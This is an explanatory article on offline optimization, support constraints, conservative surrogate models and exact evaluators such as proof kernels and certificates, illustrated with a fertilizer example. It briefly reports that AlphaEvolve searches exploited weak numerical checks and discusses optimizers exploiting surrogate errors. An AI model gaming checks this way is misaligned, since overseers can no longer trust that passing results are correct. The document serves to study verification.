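# Exact evaluators and novel AI outputs: where new solutions can be checked and where they cannot

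## What is a support constraint, and why might it rule out new solutions?

Optimization is the search for the candidate that scores highest on some measure. The candidate might be a wing shape, a protein sequence, a proof or a tax rule. An *optimizer* is whatever carries out the search. It can be a few lines of code that repeatedly raise a number in small steps, or an AI system that proposes designs and revises them according to their scores.

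A design's true score is often hard to measure. Someone has to synthesize the protein or build the robot, and testing a new aircraft can kill people. Engineers and scientists therefore often score designs with a model during the search instead of testing each one.

A *surrogate model* is a model trained on past examples to predict a candidate's score, and it is used in place of the real test. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a fixed set of designs and their measured scores. They train a neural network to predict a design's score by minimizing the average squared error on that set. An optimizer then changes a design step by step, each time in the direction that raises the network's prediction, and returns the final design as the answer.

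A *world model* predicts what an action or design would do, not only how well it would score. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, requires a world model that can answer queries about what would happen as a result of an AI system's output. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers or the spread of epidemics, and learn others from data. To choose between candidates with a world model, the optimizer also needs a rule that scores the predicted outcomes. Some world models output the score too, so they also serve as surrogates.

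When people train either sort of model on data, the data cover only some of the possible candidates. The covered region is the *support*. Outside it, the model has to extrapolate without nearby examples, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations.

### A worked example

Suppose a design is a single number x between 0 and 10, such as the amount of fertilizer on a field, and its score is the gain in harvest. The true score is 8x − x², so each added unit of fertilizer helps less than the one before, and too much burns the crop. The farmer does not know this formula, but she has measured a score of 0 at x = 0 and 12 at x = 2. The simplest surrogate that fits both measurements is the straight line 6x.

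| x | Line's prediction (6x) | True score (8x − x²) | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 10 | 60 | −20 | 80 |

If the optimizer can choose any x up to 10, it picks 10, because the line keeps rising. The line predicts a score of 60 there, but the true score is −20, which is worse than leaving the field alone. If the optimizer has to keep x at or below 2, it picks 2 and gets 12, as predicted. The best design is x = 4, with a true score of 16, but this constraint excludes it.

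The line is a reasonable model of the region the farmer measured. Its error is 6x − (8x − x²), or x² − 2x, which stays within 1 of zero between x = 0 and x = 2. Past x = 2, the line overestimates by an amount that grows at an increasing rate. The prediction also rises with x, so searching for the highest prediction finds the point with the largest error.

### Model exploitation

In this failure, which researchers call *model exploitation*, the optimizer finds candidates that score well only because the model is wrong about them. A learned model overestimates some candidates and underestimates others, and a search for the highest prediction favours the ones it overestimates. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, warn that an optimizer can easily find designs that a learned model scores far too high. They add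 that when only a very small fraction of possible designs are valid, as with proteins, the search can end on an invalid one.

The same thing happens when an optimizer searches for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) rather than a single design. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes policies that look good under a learned model but fail in the actual environment, usually because they lead to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

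A more accurate model helps, but accuracy is usually averaged over candidates like those in the data, and the optimizer does not pick typical candidates. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that a model can be right about most of the space and still be badly wrong near the optimum, where there may be little data. Yu (2026) likewise holds in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not guarantee that a world model is safe.

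The choice depends on whether the model ranks the candidates in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper states this definition for policies and suggests that it applies wherever a stand-in model guides a search. The farmer's line fits the definition because it ranks x = 10 above x = 2, while the true ranking puts 2 above 10.

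Up to x = 4, the line and the true score both rise, so they rank every pair of designs the same way, even though the line is already off by 8 at x = 4. An optimizer limited to x ≤ 4 would therefore find the best design using this faulty line. But the farmer can't tell from her two measurements that she should stop at 4.

According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the phrase "model exploitation" became established only in the late 2010s, but the problem is older and also occurs outside machine learning. They cite robotics, where controllers tuned in simulation exploit differences between the simulator and real physics. They also cite the Lucas critique of 1976 in macroeconomics, the argument that a policy derived from a model of past behaviour can fail because people change their behaviour in response to it.

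### The support constraint and the trust region

A *support constraint* is a rule that keeps the optimizer inside or close to the support. In the example, it is the rule x ≤ 2. The rationale is that if nobody can trust the model's high predictions far from the data, the optimizer should not be allowed to act on them.

The formal version comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try out new ones. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write β(a|s) for how likely the people or programs behind the record were to take action a in situation s, and π(a|s) for how likely the new policy is to take it. The constraint is then

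β(a|s) ≤ ε ⟹ π(a|s) = 0,

where ε is a small threshold. In words, if an action was too rare in the record, the new policy never takes it. With ε at zero, the rule excludes only actions that those behind the record would never have taken.

A support constraint is less strict than a requirement to imitate. Suppose a hospital's doctors gave a certain kind of patient drug A nine times in ten and drug B one time in ten, and never gave drug C. A policy that had to imitate the doctors would still prescribe mostly A. A support constraint with a low threshold would let the policy prescribe B to everyone if B did better, since B appears in the record. It would still rule out C, even if C were the best drug, because the doctors never prescribed it.

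In the fertilizer example, the farmer measured only two points, so treating everything from 0 to 2 as support assumes that the score does not swing wildly between them. Most real designs have hundreds of adjustable parts instead of one, which makes it much harder to say where the support ends.

A *trust region* is a neighbourhood of a known point within which the optimizer relies on the model. Unlike a fixed support constraint, it can move or grow after new tests. Suppose the farmer trusts her line within 1 of x = 2. The optimizer proposes x = 3, where the line predicts a gain of 6 over her current 12. She measures 15 there, a gain of 3. The model predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the gain, so she corrects it by fitting a parabola through her three measurements. The result is 8x − x² itself, which peaks at x = 4, within reach of the next step.

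She got there by testing, however, which many settings do not allow. Kim and colleagues describe offline optimization as active learning with zero rounds, because the data are complete before the search begins and no new results can correct the model afterwards. They say this is why offline methods often stay with designs that are both promising and well understood, while methods that can run new tests explore uncertain ones.

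### The dilemma

The constraint kept the farmer from a score of −20, but it also ruled out a score of 16 and every other improvement on what she already had. The true score exceeds 12 only between x = 2 and x = 6, which is entirely outside the support. The constrained optimizer therefore returned the better of her two measurements, which she already knew.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, that the point of learning from past data is to find a policy that does something different from the data, and presumably better. But standard machine learning can be relied on to be accurate only for cases drawn from the same source as the data. A candidate that departs further from past practice may therefore offer a larger gain, but the model's predictions about it are less reliable. They add that if the data contain nothing from the best region,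 it may be impossible to discover that region.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish two errors. A wide constraint admits candidates about which the model is badly wrong, while a narrow one may exclude the best candidate, so that the optimizer returns a worse one. Loosening the constraint reduces the second error but increases the first. With the farmer's line, a limit of x ≤ 3 yields a true score of 15, a limit of 4 yields 16, a limit of 6 yields 12, and a limit of 8 yields 0.

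So loosening the limit somewhat would have helped, but she can't know how much to loosen it. Her two measurements fit any score of the form 6x + c(x² − 2x) equally well. In the example, c is actually −1. If c were 0, the line would be right, x = 10 would give 60, and a limit at 2 would hold her to 12. If c were −10, a step to x = 3 would already give −12. A support constraint limits how much she can lose while she doesn't know c.

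How much a support constraint excludes depends on the data, and a design can be new without being outside the support. If the farmer had measured x = 3 and x = 5, with a score of 15 at each, the best design, x = 4, would have lain between two known points, and a constrained optimizer could have proposed it even though nobody had tried it. The constraint becomes a problem when the best candidates resemble nothing in the data, and people who hope for discoveries from an optimizer are often hoping for such candidates.

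### A way round: evaluators that do not depend on the data

The discussion so far assumes that scores come only from a model fitted to past examples. An *evaluator* is whatever assigns a verdict or score to a candidate, so it can also be a checking program, a simulator, a laboratory experiment or a person's judgement. An *exact evaluator* gives a verdict that follows from stated rules for every possible candidate, however unfamiliar.

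In the example, the exact evaluator is a program that computes 8x − x² for any x, whether or not anyone has tried that design before. The optimizer can get a true score for each whole number from 0 to 10 and return x = 4. It can still use the bad line to decide what to try first. If it starts with 10 because of the line, the evaluator returns −20 and the optimizer tries another value, so the surrogate's error wastes one calculation instead of a harvest.

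A field trial at x = 10 would also have given the right answer, because it measures the result instead of extrapolating from old data, but the farmer would have ruined a field to learn it. An evaluator can replace a support constraint as a safeguard only if it tests each candidate before anyone bears the consequences of using it, and takes few enough resources to allow many attempts.

A checker also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what a candidate must satisfy. An example is "the true score is at least 15", which the designs from x = 3 to x = 5 meet. A checker that relied on the line would wrongly pass x = 10 as well, so it would lack soundness. One that added the rule x ≤ 2 would reject every design, including the good ones, so it would lack completeness. Even a checker with neither fault tests only what is in the specification. If the farmer also cares about the river beside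 her field, and the specification leaves it out, she learns nothing about the river when a design passes.

Most real problems come without a formula. Kim and colleagues sort their field's standard test problems into groups that run from closed-form mathematical functions, through engineered systems such as robots, to scientific design in biology, chemistry and materials. They observe that along this range, evaluation tends to cost more and people tend to understand the underlying mechanism less. The fertilizer example is at the easy end because its true answer comes from a formula that a computer can apply to any x. A mathematical proof is close to that end too, since a program can check each step against the rules of logic. But nobody has rules for computing the effect of a new protein in a living body or of a new tax on an economy.

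The questions are therefore whether an evaluator that stays valid outside the data removes the need for a support constraint, and which domains have such an evaluator.

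## How do support constraints work, and how much do they cost?

A short calculation separates what a support constraint costs from what it saves. Write f(x) for a design's true score, f̂(x) for the surrogate's prediction and S for the set of designs that the constraint allows. Suppose the surrogate is never off by more than τ inside S. The optimizer returns x̂, the design in S with the highest prediction. Let s be the design in S with the highest true score. Then

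f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − τ ≥ f̂(s) − τ ≥ f(s) − 2τ.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the optimizer preferred x̂ to s. In the worst case, the model overrates the chosen design by τ and underrates the best allowed design by τ. If x* is the best design anywhere, it follows that

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − f(s)] + 2τ.

The bracketed term is how much worse the best design allowed by the constraint is than the best design overall. The loss from model error is 2τ.

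For the farmer who keeps x between 0 and 2, the line 6x is off by at most 1, so τ = 1. The best true score is 16 and the best allowed score is 12, which gives a bound of 4 + 2 = 6. She actually loses 4, because the line ranks x = 2 first among the allowed designs and the model's error does no harm. Other limits give other results:

| Upper limit on x | Price of the constraint | τ | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
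|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 48 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 160 | 36 |

The bound is lowest at a limit of about 2.4, but a limit of 4 would have caused no loss, so someone who picks the limit with the best worst-case guarantee stops too early in this example. The farmer could not fill in the table herself, since every column depends on the true formula. With more data, she could hold back some measurements and use them to estimate τ for designs like those she has already tried. But the loss from the constraint depends on designs she has never tried, so she cannot estimate it that way.

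### Distance thresholds

The simplest way to define S is by distance. The optimizer discards any candidate whose distance to the nearest measured design exceeds a threshold d. With measurements at 0 and 2 and d = 1, the farmer may go up to x = 3.

A distance threshold limits τ if scores change gradually. Suppose the true score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the prediction changes by at most K̂, and the model fits the measurements exactly. Then the error at distance d from a measurement is at most (K + K̂)d. Between 0 and 3, the true score changes by at most 8 per unit and the line by 6, so the bound at distance 1 is 14, although the largest real error is 3.

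In many design problems, performance changes much more abruptly. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a set of test problems for offline optimization, varies one angle in the front right leg of a simulated four-legged robot called D'Kitty while holding all its other parameters constant. A small change can ruin the robot's performance. When K is this large, only a tiny threshold gives a useful guarantee. Some methods therefore train a generative model on the data, so that it learns what plausible designs look like and proposes only those.

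### Conservative objective models

Instead of forbidding unfamiliar designs, an engineer can train the surrogate to give them low scores. Trabucco and colleagues do this with *conservative objective models*, which they train to minimize

½ · (average squared error on the data) + α · (average prediction for adversarial designs − average prediction for the data).

The adversarial designs are the ones that an optimizer would find if it searched against the current model. Training repeats three steps:

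1. Take a design from the data and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that most raises the model's prediction. This procedure is *gradient ascent*.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for the resulting design, raise its predictions for designs in the data, and fit the measured scores.
3. Start again with the adjusted model, which now has different weak spots.

After training, the optimizer starts from the best design in the data and takes 50 steps, the same kind and number used in training, so it stays in the region where training has already lowered inflated predictions.

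The weight α determines how strict the method is. If it is too small, the model still overestimates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, the model predicts that every step away from the data will lower the score, and the optimizer stays where it started. Since nobody can tune α against the true score in an offline problem, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on the second bracket and have the training procedure adjust α to meet it. They used one limit for all their continuous tasks and another for all their discrete ones.

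They prove that with a large enough α, the model does not, on average, overestimate the true scores of the designs the optimizer finds. The proof assumes that the true score changes gradually and uses a simplified theory of neural networks. It covers only an average near the data, so the model can still overrate a particular design. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that a few steps of gradient ascent reach only a small part of the space outside the data. They instead penalize a model if small changes to its parameters greatly change its average prediction. Adding this penalty to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%.

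### Pessimism and limits on actions

Conservative objective models grew out of offline reinforcement learning, where conservative Q-learning applies a similar penalty to estimates of an action's value. Overestimates do extra damage there because the program calculates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action that could follow. If that following action never occurred in the recorded data and its estimate is too high, the earlier action is overestimated too.

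Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) limits the choice of actions directly. It trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the record for a given situation, draws several, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues built around their support constraint, lets the policy differ more from the recorded behavior. It compares small samples of actions from the policy and the record, and keeps the difference between them below a threshold. The measured difference depends mostly on whether the policy takes actions outside the recorded range, and much less on how often it takes each recorded action. In the hospital example, the policy could therefore use drug B for everyone but not drug C, which is missing from the record.

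A third approach subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. Suppose the model's error at x is at most u(x), where u is small near the data and large far from it. The optimizer maximizes f̂(x) − u(x), the *lower confidence bound*, which never exceeds the true score. For any other design z,

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ f̂(z) − u(z) ≥ f(z) − 2u(z).

If z is the best design x*, the loss is at most 2u(x*). This bound depends only on the model's uncertainty about the best design, so the model can be very wrong about bad designs as long as u reflects those errors. The data must therefore cover the best candidate well but need not cover all the others, a requirement called the *coverage condition*. For a policy, the data must include the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take in them. The condition fails if drug C is the best drug.

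The farmer's case shows how much depends on u. Her measurements do not determine c in the formula 6x + c(x² − 2x). If she assumes c lies between −C and C, the line 6x can be off by at most C·|x² − 2x|, and she subtracts that amount.

| Assumed C | x she chooses | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 12 |

The true c is −1, so C = 1 is the smallest correct assumption, and it leads her to the best design, which is well outside her data. She loses some of the gain if she is more cautious, and can end up with a worse harvest than she already had if she is less cautious.

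### Trust regions that move

A new measurement can resolve uncertainty that the old data leave. A trust-region method uses the model to search for a better design within a radius r of the best one measured so far, then measures the proposed design and compares the actual gain with the predicted gain. If they agree well, it moves to the new design and enlarges r. If the gain is much smaller than predicted, or negative, it shrinks r. It also refits the model with the new result included. When the farmer moved from x = 2 to x = 3, she gained half of what the line had predicted, so a typical rule would accept the move and leave r unchanged.

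Enlarging S lowers one term of the bound and usually raises the other, but a new measurement can lower both because it improves the model in the region the search is about to enter. Kim and colleagues suggest using the test budget on informative designs first, then making the final choice with an offline method.

### What the comparisons found

In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues tested ten methods on eight tasks. Each method received a fixed set of designs with their scores and proposed 128 new ones. A method's result was the true score of its best proposal, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest in the full collection of designs for a task, which means a new design can score above 1. In the table, "plain gradient ascent" means a search against an ordinary surrogate with no support constraint.

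| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative objective models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Neural network architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
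| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Of the ten methods, only conservative objective models beat the best design in the data on all eight tasks. Plain gradient ascent did worse than the best design on four tasks, even though it started from the 128 best designs in each dataset. On the Ant robot task, it turned good designs into bad ones while the model predicted improvement.

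The same experiments suggest that conservatism can limit improvement. On the architecture task, conservative models barely improved on the data, by much less than the variation between runs. Bayesian optimization, which searched a surrogate without a support constraint, reached 1.079 on that task, and an evolutionary search called CMA-ES reached 0.985. CMA-ES also had the highest average on the Ant robot task, 1.214, but its results varied enormously between runs, and it scored only 0.085 on the drug task. These methods also search in different ways, so conservatism may not explain the whole gap.

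A search restricted by a generative model can return a design worse than the best one already in the data. On the Hopper task, where a design consists of 5,126 numbers, a generative method called CbAS scored 0.141, although the data contained a design that scored 1.

Three features of the benchmark make beating the data easier than it would be in practice:

- Researchers usually give the optimizer only the worse designs from a larger collection, as Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*. For the Ant robot, the optimizer sees 10,004 designs out of 25,009, so better designs certainly exist.
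- Counting the best of 128 proposals assumes that someone can test all 128 at the end. A user who can build only one would often do worse.
- On the superconductor and drug tasks, the "true" score comes from another learned model. It had more training data than the optimizer, but a high score may still exploit its errors.

Later methods have improved on these results. Lyu and colleagues compared seven methods published since 2024, including their own, on five of the tasks, and all seven beat the best design in the data every time. Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on the same five tasks. Their own method had the best average rank, 3.1, compared with 10.3 for conservative objective models and 12.0 for plain gradient ascent. Even with a penalty on the surrogate, three methods (RoMA, GABO and DynAMO-Adam) fell below the best design in the data on both robot-body tasks.

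Too much caution does more harm when the search cannot start from a good design. *ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studies problems in which the surroundings fix some of a design's features. The operator of a boiler, for example, cannot change the temperature of the incoming air. The best designs in the data may be for a different temperature, so the search has to start from a mediocre design that fits. To reach a good one, it may have to pass through unfamiliar designs, which a conservative model scores lower. Chen and colleagues argue that the search can get stuck even if the best design lies inside the support. In the usual setting, where the search starts from the top designs, they expect excess caution to make it miss a few better solutions at most.

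### What fixed data can guarantee

Better algorithms cannot remove the problem in general. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves this for maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. For example, a city may want to pick sites for ten clinics that reach the most residents. If it can count the residents that any choice of sites would reach, it can keep adding the site that reaches the most new people, which always achieves at least 63% of the maximum. A program can also learn from examples to predict the count accurately for almost any choice of sites. But no algorithm that sees only a reasonable number of examples can guarantee any fixed percentage of the maximum, no matter how the examples are chosen.

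Qian and colleagues explain that this and similar results hold because the best solution depends on a hidden grouping of the elements, and the examples look almost the same whatever that grouping is. The model can therefore predict nearly every example well and still contain no information about where the best solution lies. This can happen even with convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimize when a program can query them. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm using a reasonable number of examples can guarantee a solution whose value is closer than about 0.5 to the minimum.

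Lyu and colleagues look for conditions under which offline optimization works. Because optimization depends only on ranking designs correctly, they measure how often a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They prove an upper limit on this error equal to the sum of the ranking error on the training data, terms for the model's flexibility and the number of examples, and a term that grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data.

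An upper limit that grows with distance weakens the guarantee but does not prove that a method must fail, although Lyu and colleagues call the distance term an intrinsic limitation. In their experiment on the Branin function, a smooth test function of two variables with three peaks, they kept only the worst 60% of the designs as data. Ranking errors increased as the comparison included designs further from the data, but the model trained on rankings still recovered all three peaks. A model trained to predict values flattened the landscape and missed a high region.

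Qian and colleagues obtain a guarantee that requires accurate predictions only for the designs the optimizer checks during its search. For the clinics, these are all the sets of sites it compares. If each of these predictions is within a fraction β of the true count, their formula for ten clinics guarantees 65% of the maximum at β = 0, 59% at β = 0.01, and 30% at β = 0.1. The guarantee drops this much because small errors can compound over ten choices.

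For convex functions, they assume that the model's slope is off by at most ζ wherever the optimizer uses it. The result then exceeds the minimum by at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD,

where G is the steepest true slope, D the width of the search region and T the number of steps. More steps shrink the first term, but ζD remains however long the search runs. It plays the same role here as 2τ in the earlier bound.

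Both guarantees also need the true score to have the right shape. The clinics have diminishing returns, meaning that a new clinic adds less the more clinics there already are. Accuracy along the path is useful because this property, or convexity in the other case, connects each local step to the best solution overall. An engineer with fixed data cannot confirm either condition, since the path passes through designs that nobody has measured. Qian and colleagues say that the theory motivated their practical method but that the method does not verify the theory's conditions. Without an assumption about the true score's shape, fixed data can at most support a guarantee about the best design inside S, and even that requires a trustworthy value of τ.

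### Does good extrapolation make constraints unnecessary?

One argument against support constraints is that plain gradient ascent went beyond the data on the DNA and superconductor tasks and did well. If models extrapolate correctly, a constraint only rules out good designs.

*Design-Bench* explains how a model can produce a design that scores higher than any in its data. Suppose a design's score is the sum of separate contributions from its parts. The data may contain the best version of each part but no design that combines them all. A model that has learned the separate contributions can combine the best parts into one design. For example, with four possible letters at each position, there are 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences. If each position contributed independently, 25 numbers would determine all their scores: one for a reference sequence, and three at each position for the effects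 of switching to another letter.

Such a model extrapolates to new combinations, but every part appears in its training data. A support constraint would therefore permit the new design if applied to the parts, but exclude it if applied to whole designs. Knowing the right structure enlarges the set on which τ in the bound is small, so the model has to be right about which parts act independently and which affect one another. If two letters are each helpful but interfere when they occur together, adding up their separate effects gives the wrong answer, and data in which they never occur together cannot reveal the error.

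How densely the data cover the space also matters. For the eight-letter task, the optimizer is given 32,898 measured sequences, about half of all possible sequences. The Ant robot's body has 60 adjustable parameters, and 10,004 designs are too few to cover every combination of even two settings for 14 of those parameters. Plain gradient ascent succeeded on the eight-letter task but failed on Ant. Coverage is only part of the explanation, since the same method roughly matched the best known Hopper controller, which has 5,126 parameters.

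The farmer's parabola worked because the true score was also a parabola. If the crop had died at any dose above 3.5, her measurements at 0, 2 and 3 would have been the same, and she would still have used the parabola to choose x = 4.

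## What makes an evaluator exact, and why can it judge something unprecedented?

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a candidate that fails the specification, or reject one that meets it. Write M(x) for "x meets the specification" and A(x) for "the checker accepts x". Then

soundness: A(x) ⟹ M(x) for every x,

completeness: M(x) ⟹ A(x) for every x.

A checker's acceptances are safe if the checker is sound, meaning that every design it accepts meets the specification, even if it also rejects many good designs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes checkers for the answers of automated logic solvers. It does not aim for completeness, the ability to accept every correct answer, because a wrong rejection "costs coverage, never soundness". *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) follows the same policy for an optimizer that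 rewrites programs in the visual language Scratch, rejecting any rewrite that its checker cannot verify.

A checker's usefulness depends on its completeness, meaning whether it accepts correct solutions. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) consider wrong rejections less of a problem than wrong approvals, since a generator can keep trying until a correct candidate passes. They concede that a checker could in principle reject every correct solution.

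It also matters which good candidates a checker rejects. Rejecting half of them at random makes the search take about twice as long, but rejecting all the unfamiliar ones has the same effect as a support constraint.

### Checking a proof line by line

Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999), an entry in an online library of formal proofs, proves that 2 + 2 = 4 in ten lines:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
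|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 | Definition of 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) | Line 1, with 2 added on the left of each side |
| 3 | 4 = 3 + 1 | Definition of 4 |
| 4 | 3 = 2 + 1 | Definition of 3 |
| 5 | 3 + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1 | Line 4, with 1 added on the right of each side |
| 6 | 2 is a complex number | Earlier theorem |
| 7 | 1 is a complex number | Axiom |
| 8 | (2 + 1) + 1 = 2 + (1 + 1) | Theorem on regrouping sums, with lines 6 and 7 |
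| 9 | 4 = 2 + (1 + 1) | Lines 3, 5 and 8 |
| 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Lines 2 and 9 |

To check line 8, a program looks up the theorem on regrouping, which states that (A + B) + C = A + (B + C) whenever A, B and C are complex numbers. The program substitutes 2 for A and 1 for both B and C, confirms that lines 6 and 7 meet the three conditions, and compares the result with line 8 symbol by symbol. If someone had written 2 + (1 + 2) on the right, the comparison would fail and the program would reject the proof. The program checks the proofs of the cited theorems in the same way, down to 15 axioms.

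The program checks each line of a proof using only that line, the earlier lines it cites and the rule that connects them, without comparing the proof with others. A proof that uses a method nobody has used before still consists of such lines, so the program can check it just as reliably. A surrogate, by contrast, scores a design based on other designs.

### Certificates

The program above checks a proof that someone else has found. Without a proof, it could not tell whether the statement is true. Answers to many other problems become easy to check once someone supplies the right extra information, called a *certificate*.

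In 1876, Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, but he could not find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903, after what he later described as "three years of Sundays":

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors. The product is the same whether the factors came from years of work, a lucky guess or a neural network.

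A *certifying algorithm* produces a certificate along with each answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, it returns 6. Division shows that 6 divides both, but the user also needs to know that no larger number does. The program therefore returns two more numbers, −1 and 3, because

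6 = (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. This rules out every larger number without testing any of them.

Certificates are especially useful when the answer is that no solution exists. As Philipp points out, a solver that finds a solution can display it, but one that reports "no attack path exists" gives the user nothing to inspect. He illustrates the remedy with four conditions on two statements, x and y:

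1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x or y is false.

The certificate has two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, which breaks condition 2. So x must be true, but then condition 3 makes y true, which breaks condition 4. Each step lists which conditions to use and in what order, so the checker does not have to search. This keeps the checker small enough for someone to prove it correct.

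### What still needs trust

Proof assistants contain a lot of software for constructing proofs, but Lean has a small kernel that only checks the result. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. The same holds for proofs written by AI systems. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) bases trust on the kernel and the theorem statement, not on the model that produced the proof or how fluently the model explains it.

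This means developers can strengthen the optimizer without making false acceptances more likely. The Scratch tool has 5,352 lines of code outside its trusted part, including the whole optimizer. A bug in those lines cannot cause a false acceptance, because the checker itself derives every fact it relies on. When a surrogate scores the candidates instead, a stronger optimizer is better at finding the surrogate's errors.

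But the kernel is also software and may contain bugs. *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that a kernel is called "trusted" because correctness depends on it, which does not make it trustworthy. One remedy is to prove the kernel correct, and *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) cites Candle, which does this for the proof assistant HOL Light.

Even when the rules are exact, a program is an exact evaluator only if it applies them correctly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. For the riskiest cases, it recommends that users write the theorem statement themselves, build the proof in an isolated environment and recheck it outside, if possible with a second, independently written checker. The result still depends on Lean's logic being sound, the isolation being secure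 and the checkers not all sharing a bug.

### A ranking of evaluators

| Evaluator | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The statement follows from the axioms, even if it covers infinitely many cases |
| Exhaustive check | The statement holds for every case in a finite range |
| Certificate check | This particular answer is correct |
| Numerical computation with an error bound | The true value lies within a known distance of the computed one |
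| Finite test suite | The candidate gave the right results on the tested inputs |
| Learned judge | A model trained on examples rates the candidate as acceptable |

The top three can all be exact, and they are ranked by how much a single acceptance covers. Multiplying Cole's factors together settles his claim as firmly as a proof checker's kernel would.

*A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) reports an exhaustive check. A number is *powerful* if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it, as with 8 and 9. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. Lean's kernel checked 3,524 certificates covering the range up to 10¹⁴, and a separate Python program gave the same result for each part. The conjecture could still fail for larger numbers.

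An error bound can turn a limited number of calculations into a guarantee. Suppose a curve must stay at or above zero between 0 and 1, and a program computes its height at 11 evenly spaced points. The heights alone don't rule out a dip below zero between two points. They do if every height is at least 0.5 and the curve's slope is never steeper than 10, because every point is within 0.05 of a computed one and the curve can fall by at most 0.5 over that distance. This check is sound but incomplete, since it would reject a valid curve that stays level at 0.1.

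Without the bound on the slope, the program tests only 11 points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches with AlphaEvolve exploited checks of this kind. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well.

Software tests have the same weakness. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong answer for 2100. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, notes that tests can also fail correct programs.

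A learned judge ranks lowest because its verdict, like a surrogate's, depends on past examples. Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### How rare do false acceptances have to be?

A checker that is almost sound may be adequate for a few candidates and useless for a large search. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Then

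share of accepted candidates that are right = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

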